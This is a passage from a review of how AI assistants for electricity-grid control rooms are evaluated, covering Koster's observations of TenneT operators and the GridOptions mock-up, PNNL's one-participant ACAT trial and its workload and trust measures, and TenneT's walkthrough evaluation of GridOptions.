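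Koster observed eight operators in a room that controls part of the Dutch 110 and 150 kV grid, during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, including the handover. Koster spoke with four of them, two senior and two regular, but could ask questions only in quiet moments. TenneT allowed no photography or recording of the operators, so the evidence is notes and sketches. Senior operators handle most of the congestion, while regular operators mainly coordinate maintenance and switching in their own region. The study's findings about explaining congestion therefore come largely from two senior operators during one working day.

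Koster describes one event step by step:

1. The loading of a connection rose to 110% of its limit. The senior operator watched it, searched the surrounding grid for possible relief and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there.
2. The loading reached 120% and alarms came in. The operator tried two ways of rerouting the power in a simulation, but neither relieved the connection enough.
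3. Redispatch would have taken too long, and forcing a plant to shut down carried high risks. The operator considered isolating a section of the grid instead. A simulation confirmed that this would clear the overload, at the price of N-1 security.
4. The operator accepted that price and had a colleague carry out the switching.
5. With the connection relieved, the operator arranged redispatch to remove a surplus of 50 MW. One producer could not reduce its output by enough, so the operator added a second.
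6. While waiting for the producers, the operator looked for the cause in the forecasting program. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

Before acting, the operator needed to know the consequences of each option, and the simulation showed them. Knowing the cause became useful afterwards, when the operator could report the false declaration and have the forecast corrected. TenneT's systems held both the declared and the measured output, but no program flagged the difference. Automatically comparing the two would probably have helped this operator more than any explanation of how the forecasting model works.

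The problem was wider than this one event. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and did not include the cause of the congestion they predicted, so operators worked it out themselves from the weather, the maintenance schedule and electricity prices. Sometimes they concluded that the market would relieve the congestion, because producers would cut their output when prices fell. Because operators bear the responsibility, they checked both the software's output and their own choice before acting, and Koster found that this took a great deal of time and mental effort. Operators told Koster that they needed better and more frequent data.

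Operators already had an early version of GridOptions and compared its strategies with their own judgement. These strategies depend on forecasts from another program, so an operator who doubts a strategy has to go back through several layers of software to find the measurements and assumptions behind it.

Operators wanted less information under high pressure. At times they watched only the bar charts of line loadings on the large shared display. Koster considers any information about longer-term matters counterproductive at such moments, because the immediate problem takes all the operator's attention. Operators returned to exploring other systems once they had nothing more urgent to do.

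### How uncertainty and time pressure trade off

Koster and colleagues conclude from the sessions that operators' decisions depend on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. The day before, an operator has hours to think and can still use slow remedies, such as moving maintenance to another day. But the weather forecast may change, which could make a detailed plan useless. In real time, the operator can read the flows from the screen but has only minutes, and several remedies are no longer available. In the hours between, which grid companies call intraday, operators have fairly good forecasts and enough time to act on them. Koster considers this the best period for working out plans with an AI.

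For each period, Koster and colleagues wrote a pattern, a step-by-step script of what the operator and the assistant would do. The last row of the table, on explanation, is inferred from these patterns.

| | Real time | Intraday | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the forecast | Low | Medium | High |
| Time pressure | High | Medium | Low |
| Aim | One plan that makes the grid safe | A set of plans in stages | Groups of plans for different forecasts |
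| Operator's part | Narrow the problem, carry out the plan | Set priorities, refine and compare plans | Identify patterns in the congestion |
| Assistant's part | Fast calculation | Calculation within the operator's conditions | Calculation for several possible futures |
| Explanation that fits | Quick check of one plan | Trade-offs between plans | Comparison of forecasts |

The real-time pattern begins with an unplanned outage. The assistant reports it, and the operator reviews the existing plans for losing that equipment. The operator also wants to know whether the grid would survive losing a second piece of equipment, which engineers call N-2. The operator limits this calculation to one region and less than five minutes, then looks at the results and chooses a plan. A useful explanation at this point would give the loadings after the switching, the worst remaining failure and the steps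 to carry out, and leave the cause of the outage for later.

In the intraday pattern, the operator starts from a list of strategies and notices that most of the effective ones share one substation arrangement. The operator fixes that arrangement and asks the assistant for a new calculation for a second substation, then for another calculation because some congestion remains. The resulting plans build on one another, from a light intervention to a deeper one for use if the congestion gets worse. The assistant recalculates them with each new forecast and alerts the operator when they become less effective. The operator needs to see how much loading each additional switching removes and at what point the lighter plan is no longer enough.

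The day-ahead pattern starts with four forecasts that all contain congestion, but in different places and to different degrees. The operator selects two that disagree, has the assistant find strategies for each, and tests each set on the other forecast.

The overload at 18:00 illustrates why this swap is useful. On the original forecast, plan B left a highest loading of 88%, while plan C, the redispatch, left 97% and cost €12,000. Suppose a second forecast moves some of the wind power from the west to the east, so that plan B would leave 104% and plan C 96% (both figures invented). Plan C looked worse on loading and cost on the first forecast, but only plan C keeps the grid within its limits on both. An explanation of plan B based only on the first forecast would have missed this, however detailed it was. In the pattern, the operator waits to carry out the plan and monitors how well it holds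 up as new forecasts arrive.

Nobody has tested these patterns with operators. Koster developed them with control-room experts and had data scientists and engineers from the GridOptions project check that they were realistic. The description of real time as a period of low uncertainty also needs qualifying, because in the event with the undeclared 70 MW, the operator knew the flows but not the cause. If designers had left all diagnosis to the day-ahead screen, that operator would still have had to search several programs by hand.

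### A mock-up and two experts

Koster next derived design requirements by going through the three patterns line by line and noting what the operator would need at each step. These needs fell into six themes, and Koster treats control over the optimisation and the chance to explore one's own hypotheses as the central two. The method is partly circular, because the designers had already written scenarios in which operators direct the optimiser and test ideas. The observations give the requirements some independent support, since Koster saw operators form theories about the grid and check them in simulations, and found that the existing tools gave them no practical way to do this for plans further ahead.

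The resulting mock-up extends GridOptions. It stacks the predicted congestion, the calculations and the operator's plans along one timeline. The operator can move back through earlier forecasts to see how the predicted congestion has grown, shrunk or moved. The screen also shows how well each plan would have worked on each forecast. In one of Koster's examples, two simple plans both solve a problem at first, but only one still works after the congestion changes.

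The timeline shows uncertainty without a probability or an error margin. An operator who sees that the last five forecasts put the overload in three different places has a reason to hold back. But the timeline can look reassuringly steady when all five forecasts contain the same mistake, such as a producer's false declaration.

Koster showed the mock-up to two experts in separate one-hour online sessions. One was a TenneT researcher with control-room expertise, and the other was the lead engineer for the optimisation tool. Both considered the timeline the design's main strength. The engineer compared it to Buienradar, a Dutch rain-radar service whose users move through the images and judge for themselves where the rain is going.

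The researcher found the panel for managing calculations confusing and said it "puts focus on a system feature that is not directly relevant to decision-making". The engineer said the design required operators to be more active than the team's earlier work, which had tended to guide them through a task. The engineer also argued that an optimiser should ideally do the rest by itself once someone has set the right constraints.

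If the engineer is right, operators will eventually need little more than a quick check of the final plan, and much of the mock-up is unnecessary. Koster answers that operators should stay involved as evaluators and interpreters. The observed event gives a more practical reason to keep them involved. Nobody knew about the undeclared 70 MW, so nobody could have entered it as a constraint beforehand. An optimiser working from the forecast would also have missed it, and it took a person to find the discrepancy.

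Koster treats the experts' comments as validation of the design. They are useful evidence that TenneT could build it, but both experts were working on the control-room programme the design was made for, and neither would have to use it on shift. Koster had hoped to involve operators, but staff shortages made this impractical. Koster also argues that experts could contribute more than a few operators at such an early stage. That is fair for judging feasibility, but the experts' comments don't show whether an operator who already has six screens and a telephone would have time to use the timeline.

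### Consequences, causes and the algorithm

Neither the CAB paper nor Koster's thesis records an operator asking how an optimiser or a trained model had reached its answer. TenneT's operators wanted more frequent and more accurate data, searched for the causes of congestion, and ran simulations to learn what an action would do. The CAB workshops led to requirements for context and for comparing recommendations. Operators in both projects therefore asked mainly for help understanding the state of the grid and the consequences of their actions. This fits the reliance on simulation that Marot and colleagues report at RTE.

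The operators said they wanted better data, but Koster inferred from their behaviour that they needed reasons for the forecasts. They also had little experience with AI. People may become curious about an optimiser only after it has proposed something strange, and two half-shifts with an early-stage tool left little opportunity for that.

Operators may also need the algorithm explained as their work changes over the long term. *Being in Control*, a licentiate thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden on how changes in the power system affect control-room work, concludes that operators must understand automated systems to make informed decisions. It also concludes that their skills may shift towards finding software faults and understanding algorithms as manual tasks decrease, and calls for research into how transparent the systems are. Operators who have to take over when the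 software fails need some idea of how it can fail, even if they don't ask for this in routine work.

Much of that knowledge could come from training. On the screen, operators mainly need to know what went into the calculation, because the consequences an assistant displays are only as good as its inputs. If GridOptions had calculated a strategy from the forecast that put the facility at 0 MW, it would have shown precise but wrong loadings. To judge such figures, the operator needs to see which forecast the software used, how old it is, what output it assumes for the main producers and what it leaves out, such as maintenance crews. This fits in a few lines of text, whereas a description of the optimiser's weights would take up more room and would not have exposed the missing 70 MW.

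### Do stated needs predict what helps?

No study appears to have tested whether the explanations grid operators said they needed later improved their decisions. CAB was best placed to do this because it held several rounds of workshops and built a prototype from them, but its publications do not include an evaluation of the prototype.

Research on other tasks gives some reason for caution about relying on workshops. In the experiments Miller draws on, people benefited a little from deciding before they saw the advice, but they disliked doing so. A workshop would probably have led designers to reject this approach.

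CAB's rule that help comes on request is a milder version of the same idea. It lets operators form their own view first but doesn't force them to, so it makes no difference if they ask for recommendations as soon as an event appears. It also relies on operators to realise that they need help. In the observed event, an operator with such an assistant might have asked at 110%, or only at 120%, when it was too late for the slower remedies. An assistant that offers recommendations unasked would avoid this delay but interrupt operators who were already handling the problem. Researchers could test the rule by giving operators comparable overloads under both arrangements and recording how soon they found a safe remedy.

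Operators' answers depend on when researchers ask. Koster could talk to operators only when they were not busy. In a quiet hour, a person can easily see the value of causes, comparisons and what-if studies, but under pressure operators at times looked at little more than one set of bar charts. Workshops have a similar bias. RTE's scenario opened with a possible overload, so everyone knew which problem mattered. On a real shift, operators also have to handle alarms, phone calls and planned switching, and they may not read an explanation they welcomed in the workshop.

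Researchers can be more confident in a need that operators describe if they have also seen operators act on it. They have this evidence for the need to verify software at TenneT, where operators did so without being told to, despite having little time. The case for operators directing the optimiser themselves is weaker. It fits their habit of testing ideas, but nobody has watched an operator request several rounds of calculations during a shift, and doing so would add to their workload.

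Opinions collected after real use are better evidence than opinions about a mock-up, and TenneT's later evaluation of GridOptions included questions about transparency. However, opinions do not measure whether an explanation improves a decision. To test that, researchers would have to give operators the explanation in some sessions and withhold it in others, and include cases where it should matter, such as a plan calculated from a forecast that contains a false declaration. If operators who can see the forecast's assumptions reject the plan more often than those who see only the loadings, the explanation has helped. With so few operators available, each would have to work under both conditions, on different cases of similar difficulty.

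## Comparing an operator's work with and without the assistant

PNNL's trial of ACAT is the most detailed published comparison of one person's work with and without a grid assistant. The participant tackled the same seven grid problems under both conditions, so remembering the first attempt could have affected the second. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), the fuller of the team's two papers on the trial, gives times and scores for each run, so readers can see how much memory mattered. The team meant the trial as a pilot of their method on an immature tool, so it is weak evidence about what a finished assistant could do.

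### The tool, the room and the task

ACAT stands for Artificial Intelligence-Based Contingency Action Tool. Its developers simulated a large number of grid states with different demand and generation, ran a contingency analysis on each, and trained a neural network on the states and their violations (breaches of operating limits). When a new contingency appears, an algorithm compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out the steps needed to stabilize the grid. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations. The operator sees the result as lines of text on a large monitor.

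ACAT covered only one grid, in one fixed arrangement, and was trained only on the loss of lines and transformers. It was at level 3 on the 1-to-9 scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity, which means that developers had shown that the core idea works but had not yet demonstrated it in a realistic setting.

The trial took three part-day sessions in PNNL's simulated control room. Because of the pandemic and the time required, it had only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. He had never used ACAT, the 118-node test grid or the grid's operations manual, and he spent the first day in training.

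The operator worked at two consoles. One stood in for the real grid, and the other ran in "study mode", where he could test actions without affecting the first. In each run, he had to find the violation, work out a remedy and carry it out on the first console. When ACAT was available, he did not have to use it.

Wenskovitch and colleagues give an example of how an operator reasons without ACAT. The simulator shows that losing one line would pull the voltage at a substation down to 80% of its normal value. According to the manual, the operator has 15 minutes to correct anything below 90%, and may cut off customers if the voltage could collapse. The operator looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage and finds none. The nearest power plant is offline but available, so the operator asks for it to start. The voltage would still be too low, and no other plants are nearby, so the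 operator has to cut off customers. With ACAT, the monitor shows a full list of steps from the start, but the operator has to locate each step on the grid and check it.

Power-system engineers judged three of the seven scenarios easy (E1 to E3), three medium (M4 to M6) and one hard (H7). In E1 and E2, the loss of a line at a time of low demand pushed voltages too high. In H7, the loss of a line could have blacked out the whole system. The contingency analysis software failed to find a solution, so the participant had only the manual and, in one of the two runs, ACAT.

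### The measures

Completion time runs from when the contingency appears until the participant has implemented the remedy. Because speed alone is a poor measure and most contingencies have several acceptable remedies, the researchers also gave each remedy two penalty scores rather than marking it right or wrong. The system penalty adds up how far each component is outside its limits, so a score of 0 means that no violations remain. The action penalty measures how much the participant changed, counting each device switched and each generator started or stopped, and adding the changes in generators' output. These changes cost money and carry some risk of equipment failure.

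To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the participant with a chest harness that recorded his heartbeat. They calculated SDNN, the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats. For four gaps of 800, 860, 790 and 850 milliseconds, SDNN is about 35 milliseconds. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, explains that stress activates the body's fight-or-flight system, which makes the gaps more even, so a lower SDNN suggests a higher load. PNNL also calculated RMSSD, which uses the differences between neighbouring gaps, and LF/HF, which compares the strength of slow and fast rhythms in the heartbeat and tends to rise with load.

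After each run, PNNL's participant filled in NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s. The participant rated six aspects of workload from 0 to 5, and the researchers reported each aspect separately. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers originally weighted the ratings to calculate an overall score, and nearly a tenth of the papers at the main human-computer interaction conference in 2024 used the questionnaire.

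He also filled in the modified Madsen–Gregor questionnaire, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about a system. The sections on reliability, competence and understandability measure cognitive trust, and those on faith and personal attachment measure emotional trust. Faith is the belief that the system will do well even in untested situations, and personal attachment is a preference for working with it. After runs without ACAT, the participant answered the same questions about his operating procedures, so the trial compared his trust in ACAT with his trust in a manual.

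Finally, the researchers noted his spontaneous comments and interviewed him after each run and at the end. They did not ask him to think aloud, because talking would have disturbed the workload measurements.

### Was the participant faster with ACAT?

The table rearranges the published completion times. The last column is pieced together from remarks in the paper.

| Scenario | First run without ACAT (seconds) | Run with ACAT (seconds) | Difference with ACAT | Repeat without ACAT (seconds) | Condition he met first |
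|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 591 | 0 (from memory) | not comparable | 194 | Without |
| E2 | 462 | 103 | −359 | 190 | Not reported |
| E3 | 417 | 630 | +213 | none | With |
| M4 | 468 | 918 | +450 | 150 | Without |
| M5 | 605 | 721 | +116 | none | With |
| M6 | 289 | 148 | −141 | none | With |
| H7 | 560 | 746 | +186 | none | With |

Whether ACAT appears to save time depends on one scenario, E1. Averaged over all seven scenarios, the first runs without ACAT took 485 seconds and the runs with ACAT took 467. Excluding E1, the averages are 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it. The time for E1 with ACAT was 0 seconds because the participant had already solved the scenario twice and immediately applied his earlier solution, so it does not reflect the quality of ACAT's advice.

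Neither average is reliable. The participant was slower with ACAT in four of the six remaining scenarios. If ACAT made no difference, each scenario would be equally likely to go either way, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. Only a difference in the same direction in all six scenarios would have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The size of the difference is also uncertain. Even if the six pairs of runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would range from about 220 seconds faster with ACAT to about 380 seconds slower.

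Wenskovitch and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. They found no significant effect of ACAT on completion time (p = 0.69), and the effect of difficulty fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The scatter that neither factor explained was about 218 seconds, nearly half the length of a typical run, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. The test's degrees of freedom imply 18 runs, but the published table lists 17.

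### Learning and order

Three scenarios have a repeat run without ACAT, which shows how quickly the participant learned. His time fell from 591 to 194 seconds in E1, from 462 to 190 in E2 and from 468 to 150 in M4. On average, he needed about a third of the original time. The researchers had assumed that a day of training would be enough to limit such effects.

Wenskovitch and colleagues say the trials alternated between the two conditions and never repeated a scenario on the same day. However, by their own account, the operator used ACAT in the first two runs, M5 and H7, and in the first run of E3, the third scenario. These are three of the four scenarios in which ACAT looked slower. He took 116 to 213 seconds longer with ACAT in these three, while repeating a scenario saved him 272 to 397 seconds in others. The whole delay could be due to his meeting these problems for the first time, on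 a grid he barely knew.

M4 and M6 are more informative because practice cannot explain the differences in time. The operator had already solved M4 without ACAT, yet he took almost twice as long with it, partly because he ran more checks to confirm the recommendation. In M6, by contrast, he used ACAT first and finished in about half the time he later needed without it.

The participant attributed his short times in later trials to growing familiarity with the grid, not to remembering ACAT's earlier advice. He may have been right about most of them, but the scores in E2 suggest that he reused at least one whole solution. His repeat without ACAT and his run with it have the same action penalty, 295.57, whereas his first run scored 77.09. The paper doesn't make clear which of the matching runs came first. If the repeat did, he carried his own solution into the ACAT run. Otherwise, he may have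 carried ACAT's advice into a run meant to be unassisted.

Wenskovitch and colleagues acknowledge that the operator may have improved with practice, but note that the penalty scores did not correlate with the order of the trials. This is some evidence that practice did not explain the overall quality of his solutions, although in E1 the system penalty fell from 112.69 on the first run to 8.41 on the third.

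Seventeen runs by one person provide much less evidence than one run each by 17 people. The analysis of variance treats each run as an independent observation, but the same engineer's skill, habits and opinion of ACAT affected all of them. He formed that opinion within the first few runs, and it affected how much attention he paid to the tool afterward. If the first recommendation had been excellent, the later runs might have gone differently. More runs would have described his behaviour more precisely, but they could not have shown whether other engineers, or working operators, would react the same way.

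### The quality of his solutions

In four of the seven scenarios, no violations remained in the simulated real grid with or without ACAT. In H7, the remaining penalty was tiny without ACAT (0.88) and zero with it. The improvement in E1 came from the operator's own second attempt, which he repeated in the ACAT run.

M6 is the clearest case of a faster run with ACAT, and it would count as a success for the assistant if only time were measured. However, the run ended with a system penalty of 78.99, compared with 45.63 without ACAT. In study mode, the participant had found a remedy that cleared every violation, but he then left out one of its steps, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was wrongly confident that the other actions would be enough. The mistake was his own, since the plan he had tested would have worked.

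ACAT was associated with larger interventions. The average action penalty in the simulated real grid was 319 without it and 401 with it, and the penalty rose in four scenarios. Wenskovitch and colleagues consider ACAT to have objectively helped in scenarios M4 and E3, where the penalty fell by about half and by 13%, respectively. Practice may explain part of the gain in M4, because the penalty also fell by 23% when the participant repeated the scenario without ACAT. E3 is better evidence despite the smaller gain, because the participant first attempted it with ACAT.

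The later paper by Anderson and colleagues develops these scores further. Its penalties for voltages and power flows rise in straight-line segments guided by Weber's law, which says that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting level. In 57% of scenarios, a person with the recommender scored at least as well as the person without it on the part of the action penalty that covers continuous changes, such as changes in generator output. In 83%, the person and tool together did better than the tool alone.

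The first figure is close to what chance would produce, especially as it counts ties in the tool's favour, and it is the percentage that four scenarios out of seven would give. The second is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a tool like this. The 2022 paper cites an article by the same group on performance and trust indices, then under review at the journal that published the 2023 paper, so the two papers may report some of the same runs. Wenskovitch and colleagues had planned a larger study with several engineers. As of late 2026, no other comparison with and without ACAT appears to be public, although an undated PNNL flyer, *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, advertises the same control room for evaluating AI tools.

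### Two measures of workload that disagree

The heart signals pointed to a higher load with ACAT in most scenarios. In M5, H7 and E2, both the variation between heartbeats and the rhythm measures supported this, and in M6 only the variation between heartbeats did. In M4, all the measures pointed to a higher load without ACAT. E3 gave mixed results, and the last run of E1 was too short to analyse.

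The participant's NASA-TLX ratings hardly differed with and without ACAT. The largest difference was in M4, where he rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with ACAT, although his heart signals suggested the opposite. He may have found it tedious rather than difficult to check advice on a problem he had already solved, but a single pair of runs is not enough to establish this.

The operator's ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration averaged between 1.29 and 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 5, so even an excellent assistant could not have lowered them much. He also gave his own performance the top mark in every scenario, including M6, where he left violations unresolved both with and without the assistant, so self-rated performance evidently cannot replace a system penalty as a measure.

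The heart data have weaknesses too. M5 and H7 were the first two runs, so being new to the task may have raised the load as much as ACAT did. Some recordings were also very short. The slowest rhythm that counts towards LF/HF takes 25 seconds per cycle, so the 103-second ACAT run in E2 contains only about four cycles. The paper's detailed discussion of H7 describes the heart data as similar under the two conditions.

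In their shorter conference paper on the trial, Wenskovitch and colleagues plot the variation in heartbeat minute by minute, averaged over all runs. It started at 35 to 50 milliseconds, stayed there for two or three minutes and then fell until about the fifth minute. With ACAT, the fall came slightly earlier. They suggest that operators who trusted the tool enough to finish quickly would avoid the most demanding phase. However, the average for each minute leaves out runs that had already ended. After five minutes, the curve with ACAT can include only M4, M5, H7 and E3, the scenarios that took the operator a long time, so the low values may reflect hard problems more than time spent working.

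Bodily signals and questionnaires have given different results in other fields. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* describes 72 US Air Force clinicians in simulated flights with critically ill patients. Their heart signals clearly distinguished rest from work. Of the heart measures, only RMSSD, adjusted for each person's resting level, tracked their NASA-TLX ratings, and only for mental demand and time pressure. PNNL's researchers grouped the runs by absolute values recorded on different days, without adjusting for resting levels.

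In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, one operator's workload rating rose from 59 to 81 when the operator discovered a simulated cyber-attack, but heart rate variability also rose slightly, which would normally indicate less strain. Another operator's heart recording was too noisy to use. In simulator studies for the US nuclear regulator, described in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload, and that bodily measures detected some effects that the ratings missed.

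Using both kinds of measure, as PNNL did, is therefore sensible, and it also makes a study's conclusion about workload depend less on the choice of measure. Viebahn and colleagues used only the questionnaire for GridOptions.

### Trust scores and the interview

The participant trusted ACAT less than his procedures on every part of the questionnaire in five of the seven scenarios. His average scores in those five ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. The procedures were also new to him, so he did not trust them more simply because he already knew them, though a printed manual is a familiar kind of help.

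M5, the first run, was one of the exceptions. He rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but had very little faith in it or attachment to it. By the next run, his cognitive trust had fallen sharply and his emotional trust had risen slightly, and both soon settled. He may have given ACAT the benefit of the doubt at first, then lost cognitive trust after one or two disappointing recommendations. A single-session trial could easily miss such a change, and a score averaged over the whole trial would hide it.

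On understandability, the participant gave an average of 1.86 to the statement that he understood how ACAT would help with his decisions, compared with averages between 2.43 and 2.57 for the statements about following or predicting its behaviour. He seems to have had a fair idea of what the tool did, but not of why he needed it.

Most of the reasons came from the interview. ACAT identified places by their node number in the grid model, but operators know substations by name, so each recommendation needed translating. It proposed shedding load too often and increasing generation too rarely, and it did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are common remedies. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off any customers, and he said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it. He also felt he had too little experience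 with ACAT to judge its reliability.

These remarks are probably the most useful result of the trial. Showing substation names is a small change to the software, and the researchers would not have learned from the heart signals or the penalty scores that it was needed. Wenskovitch and colleagues also conclude that making such a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that its recommendations have to improve.

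The remarks also change how to interpret the comparison, because in many of the runs with ACAT the participant avoided using it and relied on the manual and his own knowledge. The trial therefore measured the effect of having ACAT available, which is smaller and harder to interpret than the effect of following its advice. If he ignored ACAT in a run, the developers cannot judge the quality of its recommendation from a similar result under both conditions.

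### Avoiding repeated scenarios

One way to prevent people from remembering a scenario is to give the tool to one group and withhold it from another. Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2009) did this in an earlier trial in the same control room, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*. They tested two tools that display information without recommending actions. The participants were seven professionals from three utilities in Washington State, including four working system operators. For each tool, some participants had it and the others worked without it. Two experts rated everyone's performance from recordings.

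Users of the first tool, a graphical view of contingencies, received lower median ratings than non-users on all four aspects of decision-making, while users of the second, which helps operators detect faulty measurements, received higher ones. Overall performance did not differ significantly between users and non-users of either tool. Greitzer and colleagues suspect that the participants had too little training, and the second tool may have benefited from being tested later, when participants were more used to the experiment. The groups were also too small to show a significant difference. Seven people can at best be split into groups of three and four, and even if every user had outperformed every non-user, the usual two-sided test would have given p = 0.057.

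Separate groups work better where participants are easier to find. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) describes a trial in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, split into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI support. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI, whereas comparing the first and last would also include the benefits of better alarms and procedures. ACAT's developers would face the same problem if they tested a new version with substation names against the old manual, because better labels might help even without a neural network.

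*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same project, compares 21 people who had AI support with 20 who did not. Those with support had significantly smaller pupil diameters during critical alarms, which suggests a lower mental load. Their heart rates were seven to nine beats a minute lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results point in the opposite direction from PNNL's. Students have few routines of their own, so advice may save them work that an experienced engineer does from habit. The experienced engineer has to check the advice on top of the usual work.

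When there are too few operators to split into one group with the assistant and one without, each operator can work both ways. Researchers can avoid repeating scenarios by writing two versions of each problem, such as a similar overload in two different parts of the grid. Half the operators would solve the first version with the assistant and the second without it, and the other half would do the reverse. Within each half, some would start with the assistant and others without it.

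The two versions must be equally hard, and expert judgement may not be enough to ensure that. On his first runs without ACAT, PNNL's participant averaged 490 seconds on the scenarios engineers had judged easy and 454 on those they had judged medium. Researchers could compare the versions' difficulty before the trial by timing non-participating engineers as they solve both without the assistant.

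## Evaluating an assistant in a working control room

TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions did not compare work with and without the assistant, so it adds nothing to PNNL's results on speed or solution quality. Its strength is that the participants were working operators who already had the tool in their control room, and all eight of the tool's users took part. Viebahn and colleagues chose mostly simple methods so that the evaluation would take little effort and could serve as a baseline for later releases.

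### Eight operators, then three

The researchers held every session in the control room, with one operator at a time. In the first round, each of the eight senior operators answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 sub-tasks with GridOptions. The researchers had written the sub-tasks for this tool and listed the correct actions for each. This method, called a cognitive walkthrough, tests whether a user picks the right action at each step toward a solution. A sub-task counted as a complete success if the operator finished it without help, a partial success if the operator finished it with help, and a failure if the operator gave up or wrongly thought it was finished.

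Three of the eight returned for a second round. They carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded what they did. They then rated the workload on NASA-TLX and the tool's usability on another standard questionnaire. The researchers picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The third had done less well, which allowed a rough check on whether familiarity mattered.

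This selection makes sense for measuring how demanding GridOptions is for someone who knows it well. It makes less sense for learning what the whole group thinks, because two of the three raters were among those who had found the tool easiest. The other five operators did not rate its usability or workload.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 | Sub-tasks completed, with less credit for those that needed help |
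| Trust | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 | Attitudes to AI assistants and willingness to use one daily |
| Usability | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 | How easy the tool is to learn and use |
| Workload | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 | Effort, where a low score is good |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 | Match between the operators' steps and the designers' expectations |
| Consistency | 99.3 | 3 | Similarity of the steps from one operator to another |

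### Plotting the work on a timeline

The last two measures are new and are based on the Joint Control Framework, a method that Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021 for charting how people and machines share work. Lundberg also co-authored the GridOptions evaluation.

Each point on the chart is a moment when somebody perceives something, makes a decision or takes an action. Time runs from left to right, and the height of a point shows how abstract the matter is. The overload at 18:00 from the earlier example can illustrate the six levels:

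| Level | Concerns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | What kind of situation this is | Expected congestion, not a voltage problem |
| Goals | What the operator wants to achieve | No overload after any single failure |
| Values | How good an outcome is, and at what price | 88% loading, but six switchings |
| Generic | A plan that could be reused on other days | Split substations East and South |
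| Implementation | The exact steps and their limits | The order of the six switchings, and who does them |
| Physical | Individual pieces of equipment | The position of the coupler at East |

The upper two levels concern why the operator acts, the middle two what to do, and the lower two how to do it. The GridOptions chart also has a "tool" level for actions that only open the program or one of its views.

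Before anyone uses the tool, designers can draw the pattern of use they expect, then compare it with a chart of what operators did. A difference may reveal a design flaw. For instance, if operators keep opening a substation drawing before choosing a strategy, the summary table is probably missing something they need.

### The 20 steps

The recordings of the three operators gave a pattern of 20 steps:

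- **Steps 1 to 4:** The operator decides to check the next day for congestion, opens GridOptions, decides which day and version of the data to use, and loads them.
- **Steps 5 to 10:** The operator reads the summary of the default strategy, spots the congested hours and decides to look closer. A detailed table then shows which equipment is overloaded, and by how much compared with the rest.
- **Steps 11 to 18:** The operator decides that a remedy is needed, adds the tool's strategies to the summary and identifies the best one. The operator then examines it in the same way as the default strategy.
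- **Steps 19 and 20:** The operator opens a drawing of the substation and reads off the exact switching actions.

The designers had foreseen everything the operators did, so design accuracy was 100. Consistency was slightly lower because operators already knew which switches the strategy involved and sometimes skipped the last two steps. This fits the way TenneT first deployed the tool, with a fixed shortlist of strategies that operators could get to know.

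GridOptions gives operators few ways to depart from the pattern, which makes the perfect match less impressive. Five of the six actions in the chart only open the program or change the view, and the sixth selects the data. Operators cannot enter their own plans or request a new calculation, so the recording would not show an unexpected idea.

How the researchers calculated the two scores is also unclear. They measured both as 100 minus a standard deviation around the chart, but they had derived that chart from the recordings. They say the chart is exactly what the designers expected, but they don't print a separate chart of those expectations. They also don't explain why leaving out two steps lowers consistency but not design accuracy.

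Step 14, when the operator identifies the best strategy, matters most for the grid. The chart shows that the operator made this decision, but not whether it was a good one. It also has no step for checking a strategy in another program, although Koster found that TenneT's operators routinely verified the software's output before acting on it. Either the tasks did not call for such checks, or the recordings covered only what happened inside GridOptions.

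Koster's thesis applies the same framework to a real event, the overload caused by a producer's undeclared 70 MW, and the result is much less orderly. The operator moved between several other programs without using GridOptions, and had to reassess what kind of situation it was three times: when the forecast showed no congestion, when switching failed to solve the problem, and when the false declaration came to light. In the GridOptions chart, the operator makes this judgement only once, in step 1. The framework can therefore describe difficult work, but the evaluation applied it only to a simple routine.

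### Half the users needed some help

All eight operators completed all 11 sub-tasks, four of them without help. Two others asked a question only at the end, in the sub-tasks about substation drawings. The last two needed help more often.

This is a good result for a new tool, but half the user group needed at least some help with software already in their control room, which the score of 90 does not show. The paper does not state how much credit a partial success received. If it was half a point, a score of 90 would mean that operators needed help in about 18 of the 88 attempts, most of them by the same two people.

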